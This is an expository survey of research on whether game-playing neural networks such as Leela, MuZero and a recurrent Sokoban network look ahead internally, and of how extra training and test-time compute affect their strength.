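In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) used positions further from the training data. They trained a 270-million-weight behavioural clone on ChessBench after removing every position with an unusual set of pieces, such as three white queens or two bishops of one side on squares of the same colour. The removed positions made up 0.43% of the data. They then tested the network on such positions, with no outside program to block illegal moves.

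The rules the clone had learned carried over to unusual positions. It made a legal move in every ordinary test position and in about 97% of game positions with the unusual sets of pieces. Even on artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, 90% of its moves were legal. It fully solved 54.7% of puzzles with unusual sets of pieces, compared with 58.8% of ordinary puzzles.

Its choice of moves worsened more in positions from games. It agreed with Stockfish's first choice in 56.3% of ordinary positions, but in only about 30% of those with unusual pieces. On the boards full of knights, it agreed in 2%. The 2% is hard to interpret because White has so much extra material on those boards that many different moves probably win.

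Full games of Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting back-rank pieces, measure strength better. Mészáros and colleagues had the clone play five weakened versions of Stockfish. The clone scored 61% in standard chess but 36% in Chess960. Ruoss and colleagues saw a similar drop with their 9-million-weight transformer, which was rated 2054 in standard chess and 1539 in Chess960 on Lichess.

On Lichess, however, the clone's ratings were almost the same in the two games (1550 and 1571). Mészáros and colleagues suggest that humans also depend on familiar patterns and openings, so Chess960 weakens them too, while Stockfish calculates the same way from any starting position. The opponent pools also differed, since the clone faced humans in 57% of its Chess960 games but only 14% of its standard ones.

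The clone was weakest at Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of them. It finished last against five weakened versions of an engine built for chess variants, but won 107 of its 500 games. It did better as Black, with 76 of those wins, even though it had never trained for Black's goal.

One would expect a network that relies on patterns to lose strength in unfamiliar positions, but a network that searches internally could lose strength too. Its search would have to evaluate the position at the end of each line, and if it had learned to do this from standard chess, its evaluations would be less reliable in Chess960 or Horde.

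The clone was also much weaker than the best one-pass networks. It was rated 1493 in the type of fast game in which the largest ChessBench transformer reached 2895 against humans. Stronger networks might adapt better to unfamiliar positions.

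## When does extra compute help a network trained on search?

Leela's policy network gains 566 Elo points when a tree search calls it for 400 simulations per move. A program that ran the network 400 times on the same position would gain nothing, because every run gives the same probabilities. Both programs use the same weights and a similar amount of compute, so the gain depends on how the program uses that compute.

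### Four ways to add compute

An experimenter can use extra compute on a trained network by running it again on the same position, sampling several moves from its output, running it for more steps if it is recurrent, or having a search program call it on other positions. Only the extra recurrent steps can continue a computation inside the network.

| Compute setting | What the extra compute does | Can it extend the computation inside the network? |
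|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the pass | repeats the same activations | no |
| Sampling several moves | draws again from the same probabilities | no |
| More recurrent steps | continues from the network's current state | yes |
| External search | runs separate passes on other positions | no |

Unless the program adds randomness, rerunning the network on the same position gives the same move, whether the network matches patterns or compares ten lines of play internally. The return to rerunning is therefore certain to be flat, and measuring it provides no evidence about which of these the network does.

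In the position that Lin and colleagues examined, Leela's network gave a probability of 35.8% to a pawn capture and 28.8% to a queen capture that was checkmate. A program that samples many moves and plays the most frequent one will almost always choose the pawn capture. A program that can recognise checkmate will play the queen capture as soon as it is sampled, which happens within five samples about 82% of the time (1 − 0.712⁵). Both programs sample from the same probabilities, so the improvement comes entirely from recognising the better move.

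If a recurrent network is searching internally, more steps could let it examine more lines of play, provided it has learned to keep searching. The Sokoban network's thinking steps are one example. Filler tokens carry no information, but they can also affect a language model's computation because they give it more activations to work with.

External search runs the network on positions that could arise later in the game, using an ordinary forward pass for each one. If a network looks three plies ahead internally and a search program runs it on positions four plies into the future, the combined player can look seven plies ahead, although the network still looks only three. A gain in strength shows that the program made good use of the network's outputs, but not how the network produced them.

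### MuZero with more time to plan

MuZero's search is external because an outside program selects which moves to simulate, averages the values and picks a move. The boundary between internal and external search is harder to see here because the simulated positions exist only as activations. MuZero's learned model includes a dynamics network, which takes the representation of a position and a simulated move, and predicts the next representation.

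*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* reports an experiment in which DeepMind's researchers took a fully trained MuZero and changed only the amount of search. In Go, MuZero had trained with 800 simulations per move, which took about 0.1 seconds. The researchers gave it up to 10 seconds per move and compared it with AlphaZero given the same time. MuZero kept getting stronger as its time increased, and it matched AlphaZero even though it relied on a learned model of the game.

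Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2020) later reported in *MuZero* that increasing search time from 0.1 to 50 seconds per move added more than 1,000 Elo, which they compare to the difference between a strong amateur and the strongest professional. That increase in time is about nine doublings, so each doubling added more than 110 points on average. By the Elo formula, a 110-point advantage gives an expected score of about 65% against the same player with half the time.

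The learned model may still be a handicap in very long searches. In *MuZero beats AlphaZero*, a Go forum discussion, lightvector says that AlphaZero pulls ahead at the longest thinking times because MuZero's representation of the board gets less accurate with each pass through the dynamics network. This is plausible, since MuZero trained on sequences of only five imagined moves, but it is one player's interpretation of a published graph, with no experiment to test it.

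Other Go networks also benefit from extra search. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a network with KLENT, a policy optimisation method, then added a standard tree search and tested it on a 9×9 board with 0 to 800 simulations per move. The network grew stronger as the number of simulations increased.

MuZero's curve for Atari video games is much flatter. DeepMind's researchers averaged its results over 57 games, after converting each score to a common scale:

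(MuZero's score − random player's score) / (human's score − random player's score).

MuZero had trained on these games with 50 simulations per move. Its average score improved slightly up to about 100 simulations, then levelled off and eventually fell a little. It also played well with a single simulation, where the policy network alone chose the moves. The researchers suggested that the policy had "learned to internalise the benefits of search" by the end of training.

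This suggestion is about how well the policy plays, not how it works. A policy close to the fixed point of its training gains little from the search it learned from, whether it recognises patterns or looks ahead. The paper also offers another explanation for the flat curve, which is that MuZero's model is probably less accurate for Atari games than for Go, and this would make long searches less reliable.

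The average also combines games with very different room for improvement. With 50 simulations, MuZero scored 21 in Pong and 100 in Boxing, the highest possible score in each, so more search could not have helped. In Montezuma's Revenge, it scored 0. Games in which MuZero far outscored humans dominate the average. On the common scale, Time Pilot counts for about 285 and Pong for about 1.2. Search could therefore make a large difference in some games without changing the average much.

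In at least one Atari game, the policy had not absorbed all the benefits of search. A network trained on Ms. Pac-Man did better with search than without it at every stage of training tested. In Go the benefit was much larger and also persisted throughout training.

### Search during training and search at test time

Search can be important for training even if it adds little afterwards. To separate these effects, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues trained versions of MuZero on eight tasks in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*. They varied the use of search in computing the policy's training targets, choosing moves during training, and choosing moves at test time. They scored each version on a scale from 0 for an untrained network to 100 for the full MuZero.

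The version with the least search looked only one step ahead to compute its targets, and had a median score of 46.7. Using a deeper search for the targets raised the score to 68.5, while instead using search to choose moves during training raised it to 66.7. A version that did both reached 90.3, and adding search at test time raised the score by only another 9.7 points, to 100.

The benefit of searching at test time varied widely between tasks. The table compares the version that used search for both training purposes with the full version, which also searched at test time. The raw scores are medians over ten training runs, and the last column uses the scale from 0 to 100.

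| Task | No search at test time | Search at test time | Score without test-time search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (balancing a double pendulum) | 203 | 620 | 32.6 |
| 9×9 Go (games won against the program Pachi) | 40% | 72% | 55.5 |
| Humanoid (standing up) | 692 | 788 | 87.7 |
| Sokoban (puzzles solved) | 85% | 97% | 88.1 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 41,960 | 45,347 | 92.5 |
| Cheetah (running) | 840 | 886 | 94.8 |
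| Minipacman (a simplified Ms. Pac-Man) | 300 | 310 | 96.8 |
| Hero (rescuing miners) | 29,970 | 29,917 | 100.3 |

Hamrick and colleagues conclude that only Acrobot and Go benefited strongly from search at test time. The other six tasks gained mainly from search during training. In Hero, searching at test time made practically no difference.

In Sokoban, search raised the share of solved puzzles by only 12 percentage points, but this cut failures from 15% to 3%. Search during training was essential. When MuZero used deep search only to choose its training moves, and not to compute its training targets, it solved no puzzles.

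Some of the differences in the table may have another cause. Without search, the program chose its moves at random according to the policy's probabilities, instead of always taking the most probable move, so it would sometimes play a poor move even when the policy preferred a good one.

Quite a shallow search can train a good policy. When Hamrick and colleagues limited the tree to two steps during training, the policies still performed reasonably well, even in Sokoban and Go. The number of simulations mattered more than the depth of the tree. Policies generally improved with more simulations, but in many tasks too many during training made them worse.

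### Training compute for test-time compute

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Andy Jones measured how much search during training can replace a given amount of search at test time in the game Hex. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks of different sizes, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, and saved 2,800 snapshots of them at different stages. For this measurement, he tested snapshots trained on the 9×9 board with searches of 1 to 512 nodes.

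Jones found that ten times as much training compute could replace about fifteen times as much test-time compute at the same Elo. The trade continues until the search has only one node. For a fixed strength, this means that

test-time compute ∝ (training compute)<sup>−1.18</sup>,

because log₁₀ 15 is about 1.18. Doubling the training compute therefore cuts the test-time compute needed by a factor of about 2.3.

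If a network needs a 450-node search to reach a certain strength, a network of the same size trained with ten times the compute should need only 30 nodes, and one trained with a hundred times the compute should need two. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* gives a figure of about 4.12 million arithmetic operations per node for one of Jones's networks. At that rate, the search would shrink from about 1.9 billion operations per move to 124 million, and then to 8 million. If the extra training compute went into a larger network, each node would take more operations, so the same test-time compute would search fewer nodes.

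Which option is cheaper depends on how often people use the network. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the example of someone who has spent £1 million on training and £1 on inference. At Jones's rate, spending £15 on inference would bring the same improvement as spending £10 million on training. But if the £1 pays for a single answer, the extra £14 is spent on every answer, while the extra £9 million of training is spent only once, so the extra training becomes cheaper after about 640,000 answers.

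Jones also found that, between random and perfect play, the best networks gained about 500 Elo for every tenfold increase in training compute. Combined with the exchange rate, this implies about 130 Elo for each doubling of test-time compute. The figure for MuZero in Go was a little over 110. The two figures come from different games with separate rating pools, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

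These gains eventually level off. For each snapshot, Jones found an S-shaped curve, with the steepest gains in the middle and little change at either end. The best snapshots played about as well as MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. Once a player reaches perfect play, its return to extra compute is flat because it cannot improve further.

The exchange rate between training and inference compute comes from small networks playing one game. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that Neumann and Gros found a similar relation between strength and training compute in Connect Four and Pentago. Their result is further evidence for how strength scales with training compute, but it does not give the exchange rate in those games.

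More recent work examines a related trade in language models, where the extra compute pays for several attempts at each problem. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) uses the following formula for the loss of a model with *N* weights, trained on *D* tokens and allowed *k* attempts:

loss = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup> + *G*/*k*<sup>γ</sup>.

The other letters are constants fitted to data. More attempts reduce only the last term, and each doubling reduces it by less, so they cannot bring the loss below the sum of the other three terms. Making *k* attempts takes about 2*Nk* operations per token, so a model half the size can make twice as many attempts with the same compute. This can make it worthwhile to train a smaller model on more data than usual.

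The formula has no fixed exchange rate like the one in Hex, because the value of another attempt depends on how many the model has already made. It also depends on how the program chooses between attempts, which *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analyses in a simplified mathematical model. In that analysis, more attempts are a better use of compute than more training data if the program can score answers accurately and the task is fairly easy. The advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

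### One policy, several return curves

Hamrick and colleagues also tested their finished networks with larger searches, using up to 625 simulations per move in every task except Go. More simulations improved the scores in Acrobot and Sokoban, lowered them in Minipacman, and had no clear effect in the other four tasks. At 625 simulations, the median score was 4.7 percentage points lower than with the original number of simulations. Errors in MuZero's learned model may have accumulated as the searches grew.

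A further experiment replaced the learned model with the real game simulator but kept the trained policy and value networks. More simulations now improved scores in every task except Hero, though most gains were small, with a median of about 2 percentage points. In Ms. Pac-Man, the rank correlation between the number of simulations and the score was −0.23 with the learned model, statistically indistinguishable from zero. With the simulator it was 0.97, and 625 simulations more than doubled the score. The simulator gave the search an unfair advantage, however, because it contained information hidden from the player, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible.

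Changing the search method could also turn a gain into a loss. Hamrick and colleagues tried breadth-first search, which examines every move at one depth before going deeper and ignores the policy's probabilities. Any amount of it made performance collapse, even with the real simulator. With five simulations in Sokoban, the program tried each of the five possible actions once and chose the one with the highest estimated value. It did much worse than the policy alone, probably because the value network is less accurate after moves the policy would rarely make. MCTS mostly avoids those moves because the policy guides it.

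The benefit of search also depends on how familiar the task is. Hamrick and colleagues trained networks for Minipacman on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones. Search using the simulator helped most in the networks that had seen few mazes, but their scores levelled off far below what training on the test mazes would have achieved. Search could make up for some missing experience, but it still relied on a policy and value network that had learned from too few examples.

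Language models show a similar dependence on the task. *Latent Poincaré Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a language model with an added component that estimates the value of partial solutions and guides an MCTS. With the trained model fixed, increasing the search from 1 to 128 simulations raised accuracy from about 30% to 56% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and from about 75% to 88% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Most of the improvement came within the first 16 simulations, so an experiment that started at 16 would have shown a much flatter curve for the same model.

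A return curve therefore depends on the task and how the extra compute is used, as well as on the network. Rerunning the Ms. Pac-Man policy on the same screen gives a flat curve, and searching longer with its learned model gives no clear gain, but searching with the real simulator gives a steep curve. The policy's weights are the same in all three cases, so what it computes in a single pass is also the same.

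## Does a chess network look ahead within a single pass?

When Leela's policy network finds a surprising winning move, it often relies on information about the square it will move a piece to on its following turn. Jenner and colleagues showed this by changing the network's activations partway through a forward pass and measuring the effect on its choice of move. It is harder to tell whether the network calculates those future moves or recognises tactical patterns that include them.

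### One token for each square

Leela's network is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Like the Chessformer, it treats each of the 64 squares as a separate unit, as a language model does with each token, or piece of text. Each square has 768 activations, and each of the 15 layers updates them.

The squares exchange information through attention heads. For every pair of squares, a head computes a weight that determines how much information it copies from one to the other. A head therefore has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention weights, which depend on the chess position, unlike the weights that training adjusts. The network has 24 heads per layer, or 360 in total, so it computes about 1.5 million attention weights for each position.

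After the last layer, the network scores each move using only two squares: the source, which the piece leaves, and the target, where it lands. It computes a vector *u*<sub>s</sub> from the activations on the source square *s* and a vector *v*<sub>t</sub> from those on the target square *t*, and multiplies them:

score(*s* → *t*) = *u*<sub>s</sub> · *v*<sub>t</sub>.

It then excludes illegal moves and converts the remaining scores into probabilities.

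In the puzzle where White sacrifices a knight on g6 and then mates the king on h8 with a rook on h4, the score of the knight move depends on the final activations on g6 and on the knight's starting square. If the network takes the rook's mate into account, information about it must reach one of those squares before the last layer. Jenner and colleagues guessed that this information would start on h4, because the network might store future moves on the squares they involve, as it does with the current move.

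### Choosing positions that need look-ahead

The experiments began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a recorded best line of at least three plies. A network can solve many puzzles from the general appearance of the position, so the easy ones were filtered out using Little Demon 2, a much weaker Leela network with 390,000 weights. The network being studied has 109 million.

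A puzzle had to meet three conditions:

- The weak network gave no more than 10% to any of the solver's moves.
- Leela's network gave at least 50% to every one of those moves. If it had missed the solution, there would be no reason to expect the winning line among its activations.
- The weak network gave at least 50% to the opponent's reply, so the line was predictable.

These conditions left 22,500 puzzles.

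For each puzzle, the team also needed an altered position for activation patching. They generated a few hundred candidates by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece. A good alteration spoils the winning move for a reason that a weak player would overlook. They therefore kept candidates that cut Leela's probability for the move to below 10% but barely changed the weak network's probability for it. They dropped those that greatly improved the position for the side to move, since these often just introduce an even better move. From the rest, they picked the one that changed the weak network's probabilities least.

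In the knight puzzle, the altered position differs on h6. This square lies between h4 and the black king, so a piece there would block the rook's check.

### Patching the square of a future move

The experimenters patched in the activations from the altered position, one square and layer at a time, and measured the change in the log odds of the correct move, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability the network gives that move.

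In the knight puzzle, the most important square changes across layers. In the early layers, patching h6 does the most damage, because it is the only square where the two inputs differ. In the middle layers, h4 becomes important, although the rook does not reach it until two plies after the knight move. In the late layers, g6 matters most, because the network is about to read the score of the knight move from it.

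The same sequence appeared on average across the 22,500 puzzles. After layer 10, patching the target square of the third move lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, the team found the other square in each puzzle that lowered the log odds most when patched, excluding the altered square and the targets of the first and third moves. The average reduction was only 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to about 37%. This comparison favours the other squares, because it uses the largest of 61 effects in each puzzle.

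### How information gets from h4 to g6

When Jenner and colleagues patched the output of one attention head at a time, the twelfth head in the twelfth layer, L12H12, had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest of its 4,096 attention weights was the one carrying information from the third move's target square to the first move's target square. In the knight puzzle, that weight carries information from h4 to g6.

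They then set this weight to zero. In more than 10% of the puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5, enough to reduce a 50% probability to 18%. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero all at once usually did much less damage. In most puzzles, though, removing the one weight had a smaller effect, so the network must have other ways to use information about the future square.

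They also found heads whose attention follows the moves of a particular piece. By inspecting a sample of positions, they identified 22 heads for knight moves, 27 for bishop moves and 29 for rook moves. A rook head connects squares along ranks and files. Such heads could help the network work out what a piece would do after a future move.

To test this, the team blocked these heads from carrying information out of the third move's target square. If the third move was a rook move to h4, for example, they blocked the rook heads there but left the connection to the rook's starting square intact. The network could still represent the move but had more difficulty working out its consequences. They used only puzzles with lines longer than three plies, so that the third move still had some.

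In 60% of these puzzles, the intervention lowered the log odds of the correct first move by at least 1.5. Blocking heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect. The network therefore depends on information about how that type of piece moves from the future square.

### Reading the third move with a probe

The patching experiments show that the third move's target square matters, but not that the network represents the move itself. Jenner and colleagues therefore trained a probe to predict where the third move would land. The probe takes the first move's target *t*₁ from the network's output and gives every square *y* the score

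(*U h*<sub>y</sub>) · (*V h*<sub>t₁</sub>) + *c*,

where *h*<sub>y</sub> stands for the activations on square *y*, and training sets the matrices *U* and *V* and the constant *c*. The square with the highest score is its prediction. The design copies the way L12H12 computes its attention between two squares.

The team trained the probe on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. Its accuracy peaked after layer 12, where it identified the third move's target in 92% of puzzles. A probe can sometimes solve a task by itself from raw information about the board, so the team also trained the same kind of probe on a copy of the network with random weights. That probe was right in only 15% of puzzles, which shows that the first one owed most of its accuracy to what Leela's network had learned.

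The 92% figure applies only to puzzles that the network solves and that have one clear best line, so it does not measure how often the network looks ahead to the move after its next one in ordinary positions.

### Limits of the evidence

Jenner and colleagues make no claim about how often the network looks ahead in ordinary play. Their puzzles are unusually hard, and most involve sacrifices. In 83% of them, the first and second moves land on the same square, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. The figure was 47% in the set they selected these puzzles from. In the 17% of their puzzles where the two moves land on different squares, the effects were generally much weaker, and removing the single weight in L12H12 even did less damage than removing all the others.

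They also do not know what algorithm the network uses. They found several components that take part in look-ahead, but not a complete procedure. Because they tested only a single line of play, their results do not show that the network searches.

The role of the opponent's reply is also unclear. Patching the reply's target square had little effect when that square differed from the first move's target. The team suggest that the replies in their puzzles may be too obvious to need much computation, or that hiding the opponent's best reply does not make the first move look any worse. The results would also fit a network that connects its own moves without playing through the whole line.

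Looking ahead also does not guarantee that the network plays the winning move. Sandmann and colleagues found that Leela's network sometimes favours a winning move in its middle layers but gives another move in its final output, which they attribute to a learned preference for safe moves.

### Longer lines

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) applied the same methods to the fifth and seventh plies, which are the player's third and fourth moves, counting the one the network has to choose. The abstract describes the result as looking "up to seven moves ahead", but the evidence is much weaker for later moves.

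Patching the fifth move's target square had a measurable effect in most types of five-ply puzzle. For the seventh ply, Cruz tested about 2,200 further puzzles and found only a small effect. A probe for the seventh move's square did only slightly better than one trained on a random network. The seventh ply therefore seems close to the limit of the network's look-ahead. A fixed number of layers must also restrict how much the network can calculate in one pass.

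The results also depend strongly on the type of puzzle. Cruz labelled the puzzles by the squares where successive moves land. The knight puzzle is a 112 because its first two moves land on one square and its third lands on another. If all three squares differ, the label is 123. L12H12 was the most important head in 112 puzzles, but patching any single head had little effect in 123 puzzles. L12H12 also mattered more when the line ended in checkmate. In longer lines without mate, another head in the same layer, L12H17, was more active.

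Part of this mechanism seems to work at several points in a line. The fifth move's square mattered most when the third and fourth moves both landed on another square, as the first and second do in a 112 puzzle. Cruz found that L12H12 could carry information from the fifth move's square to the first or third move's square, as well as from the third to the first. The pattern had exceptions and was less regular at the seventh move, but it suggests that the network reuses one mechanism at different depths rather than learning a separate one for each.

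Probes also decoded the opponent's moves with high accuracy, although patching the squares of those moves had no clear direct effect. The network may therefore represent the moves and use them indirectly, in a way the patching did not detect.

### Two lines at once

Cruz also looked for signs of a second line, using positions where Leela's network gave at least 30% probability to each of two first moves, and then at least 70% to the next two moves along each line. The first and third moves of the two lines had to land on four different squares. Of about 4 million Lichess puzzles, only 609 met these and several other conditions.

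For two lines, A and B, patching the square of line B's third move often made the network more likely to choose the first move of line A, and vice versa. Cruz concludes that the network considers several sequences of moves.

Because the probabilities must add up to one, A's probability can rise even if nothing inside the network compares A with B. The rise is therefore weaker evidence of a comparison than it may seem. Suppose the two moves have equal scores, so each gets 50%. If patching lowers B's score by 1 and leaves A's unchanged, A's probability rises to 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−1</sup>), or about 73%.

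The experiment provides evidence that the network uses future squares from two lines in the same pass. Cruz also found that L12H12 appeared to carry information back along each line separately. This would amount to a small search if the network generated both lines, judged where they led and based its move scores on those judgements. But the result would be the same if the network recognised two patterns separately and each added to the score of its own first move.

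### Separate pathways for candidate moves

Lin and colleagues traced how a later and larger Leela network, BT4, arrives at different candidate moves. BT4 also has 15 layers, but each has 32 attention heads and 1,024 activations per square. They trained simpler substitutes for the network's components. These substitutes break its activations into features that are easier to interpret, such as one that responds to an opponent's knight and another that responds to squares a rook defends. The substitutes are approximate, and some reproduce only a little over 60% of the variation in the original output.

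To find a move's pathway, the team removed features one at a time and measured how the move's probability changed. They then took the 100 most influential features for each of the network's top two moves. The overlap between these two sets is the number of features they share divided by the number that appear in either. The last column below gives the average overlap as an approximate number of shared features.

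| Positions | Average overlap | Shared features out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7.05% | 13 |
| Favourite ahead by at least 80 percentage points | 1.63% | 3 |
| Favourite ahead by at most 20 percentage points | 8.39% | 15 |
| Both moves start on the same square | 13.7% | 24 |
| Random features, for comparison | 0.17% | fewer than 1 |

Two candidate moves rely mostly on different features, though they share far more than expected by chance. The features in one move's pathway also affect each other much more than they affect those in the other move's pathway. Lin and colleagues describe this as parallel reasoning.

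The network's design could produce much of this separation without any search. The network scores each move from that move's source and target squares, so information about different moves has to be collected on different squares. The greater overlap between moves that share a source square fits this explanation. Lin and colleagues found that by the last layer, nearly all the influence on a move came from features on its source and target squares.

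They also traced the knight puzzle through BT4. Features for the rook's attack were active on h4, and a feature in the last numbered layer carried this information back to g6. The network also represented the h7 pawn's defense of g6. The basic finding about look-ahead therefore holds for a second Leela network, at least in this puzzle.

The position in which the network preferred a pawn capture to checkmate on h7 is harder to reconcile with a search that checks where each move leads. When the researchers removed White's pawn from g2, the probability of the mating move rose from 28.8% to 91.7%. Suppressing the feature that detects the pawn had almost the same effect. The pawn seems to have nothing to do with the mate, so a program that tried the mating move and recognised checkmate would choose it either way.

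Lin and colleagues suggest that the pawn makes the network overrate its defensive position and favour a quieter move. The network represented relevant facts, such as that the bishop controlled h7 and that no rook defended that square, but these did not determine its move. This is only one position, and the network may look ahead better in others.

### Skill and the depth of attention

If a chess network looks ahead across successive layers, a stronger player might make more use of the later ones. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) tested a related idea with Maia-3, a separate network from Leela's. Maia-3 has 23 million weights and eight layers, and was trained to imitate human players. One of its inputs is an Elo rating, so an experimenter can make it play like a weaker or stronger human without changing its weights.

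Litman removed each of its 128 attention heads in turn and recorded how much the score of a chosen move changed. If *m*<sub>l</sub> is the total size of these changes for the heads in layer *l*, their average depth is

Σ<sub>l</sub> *l* · *m*<sub>l</sub> / Σ<sub>l</sub> *m*<sub>l</sub>.

The main test used forks, moves that attack the king and queen at once. When the Elo input rose from 700 to 2500, the average depth increased by 0.88 layers for knight forks and by a little over half a layer for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks. The average depth increased at each of the 18 steps between those ratings.

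These results do not show that the network looks further ahead at higher ratings. The average depth also increased for quiet moves and for blunders, even as the blunders became less likely. Litman measured how much more the depth increased for the correct move in a puzzle than for the best other move. The extra increase was 0.154 layers for mates in one, 0.098 for mates in two and 0.115 for mates in three, with overlapping margins of error. If deeper attention meant longer look-ahead, one would expect the extra increase to be larger for longer mates.

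For sacrifices, the extra increase was indistinguishable from zero, although sacrifice puzzles gave the strongest evidence of look-ahead in Leela's network. The two networks were trained for different goals, so the results do not contradict each other. In Maia-3, the later heads that gained the most importance seem to specialise in tasks such as finding squares from which a knight could fork two pieces.

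The Elo input does not change the amount of inference compute either, because all eight layers run at every setting, though the setting affects what they compute.

### Could these be patterns learned as wholes?

In *What is the difference between multi-move pattern recognition and lookahead/search?*, an online discussion of the work by Jenner and colleagues, a critic argues that recognising tactical patterns would produce the same evidence. A network could learn that a knight move to g6 is promising when the king is on h8, a queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook can reach the h-file. With more training, it could learn that the move fails if a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the check, or if a black knight on g2 guards h4.

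Such a network's choice would still depend on whether the rook can use h4. Patching that square would damage the choice, which accounts for the drop of 1.88 in log odds. This explanation also accounts for the probe result, because if the network recognises a pattern of a sacrifice, a capture and a rook move to h4, a probe should be able to read the rook's destination. The random-weight control does not help decide between the explanations, because a network with random weights has learned neither patterns nor look-ahead.

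The results for the attention heads suggest that the network combines general parts, such as the moves of each piece and a way of passing information from later moves to earlier ones. They are harder to explain if the network learned each tactic separately. The rook heads apply the rook's moves to a square where no rook stands yet. L12H12 does similar work in many different puzzles, and Cruz found signs that it also does so at different points in a line.

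The critic accepts that the network may contain general parts of this kind, but still regards the result as pattern recognition. For the critic, the crucial test is whether the network can handle a new combination. Suppose that in training it had never seen a bishop block the rook's mate. A player who looked ahead would imagine the rook move, see the bishop's reply and reject the sacrifice, whereas a pattern recogniser would play the sacrifice even if it knew how bishops move.

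In reply, one of the paper's authors questions whether there is a clear boundary. A network trained on a position where a bishop blocks a rook's mate on h4 might recognise the same defence when the rook is on h3. A more general network might recognise it on any file, and a still more general one might apply the idea to a trapped queen. The author would place Leela's network somewhere in the middle.

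The evidence fits something between a store of separate patterns and a fully general procedure. The reuse of heads counts against separate patterns, while the dependence on sacrifices and checkmates counts against a general procedure. The effect of the pawn on g2 suggests that learned associations can outweigh a simple calculation. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

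None of these studies controlled which tactics the network saw in training. The closest evidence comes from Mészáros and colleagues' behavioural clone, which solved almost as many puzzles with unfamiliar sets of pieces as it did ordinary puzzles. However, many of the tactics in those puzzles may have been familiar.

The disagreement is therefore mainly about how general the network's procedure is. If look-ahead only requires using information about future moves, both accounts imply that Leela's network looks ahead in many of these puzzles, even though rerunning it brings no improvement.

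The critic proposes an experiment to separate the two accounts. Researchers would train a network to predict both the best move and whether a position contains a forced mate. They would remove one tactic from the training examples for mate prediction but keep it in those for moves. The network would then learn to play the tactic without learning that it leads to mate. If it could look ahead, it should be able to follow its own moves and recognise the mate at the end, but the critic expects it to fail.

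The paper's author expects the experiment to succeed if the missing tactic is narrow and the two predictions share most of their computation. But the shared computation could then produce that success without the network following the line to its end, so the experiment might not settle the question either.

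## What does a Sokoban network gain from extra thinking steps?

Leela's policy network can't use extra thinking time, but a recurrent network can keep computing before it moves. When Guez and colleagues made their recurrent Sokoban network wait a few time steps before its first move, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels.

### A puzzle with irreversible mistakes

In Sokoban, a player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The levels in these experiments are 10 × 10 squares, including the outer wall, with four boxes and four targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner can never move again, and a box against a long wall can only slide along it. If that wall has no target, the push that put the box there has lost the level, although the player may not find out until many moves later.

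Boxes can also block one another, so the order of pushes matters. Culberson showed in 1997 that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which means no known method can solve every level quickly as levels get larger.

### How the network works

Guez and colleagues called their design the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. An LSTM is a recurrent network with gates that control what it keeps in memory. In a ConvLSTM, the memory is laid out like the board, and in the DRC each layer's memory holds 32 numbers for every square. A layer updates its memory *c* and produces an output *h* as follows:

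*c*<sub>new</sub> = *f* ⊙ *c* + *i* ⊙ *g*, and *h* = *o* ⊙ tanh(*c*<sub>new</sub>).

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The gate *f* sets how much of the old memory is kept, *i* sets how much of the proposed new content *g* is added, and *o* sets how much the layer passes on. The layer computes these quantities for each square from the board and recent outputs on that square and its eight neighbours. It also receives a summary of the whole board, so that information about distant squares arrives sooner.

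The main version has three such layers and runs through them three times per time step. If *F* stands for one run through the three layers, *x*<sub>t</sub> for the board at time *t* and *s*<sub>t</sub> for the network's state, then

*s*<sub>t</sub> = *F*(*F*(*F*(*s*<sub>t−1</sub>, *x*<sub>t</sub>), *x*<sub>t</sub>), *x*<sub>t</sub>).

During a thinking step, the board stays the same but the network's state keeps changing. With *k* thinking steps before the first move, the network chooses that move using 9(*k* + 1) layers of sequential computation. Six thinking steps raise the total from 9 layers to 63, with the same weights.

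During reinforcement learning, the network gains 10 points for completing a level and 1 for each box it pushes onto a target. It loses 1 for each box it pushes off a target and a small amount for every step. It outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the reward still to come. Training makes a move more likely if it leads to more reward than estimated. No separate program predicts the results of the network's moves.

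### Three behavioural marks of planning

Guez and colleagues proposed three behavioural signs of a planner: it should cope with unfamiliar situations, learn from relatively little data, and make good use of extra thinking time.

The networks were trained on 900,000 computer-generated levels and tested on new ones. After a billion training steps, the DRC solved 99% of the test levels. A large ResNet, a network with many layers but no memory between time steps, solved 96%. ATreeC and Value Iteration Networks, two designs with built-in planning procedures, solved 57% and 56%. When levels had seven boxes instead of the four used in training, the DRC's success rate fell by 3.5%, compared with 18.5% for a small DRC that applies a single layer once per step.

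These results show that the DRC learned something general, but the ordinary levels do not require much planning over time. Guez and colleagues trained a small DRC whose memory they erased at every time step, and it still solved about 95% of these levels.

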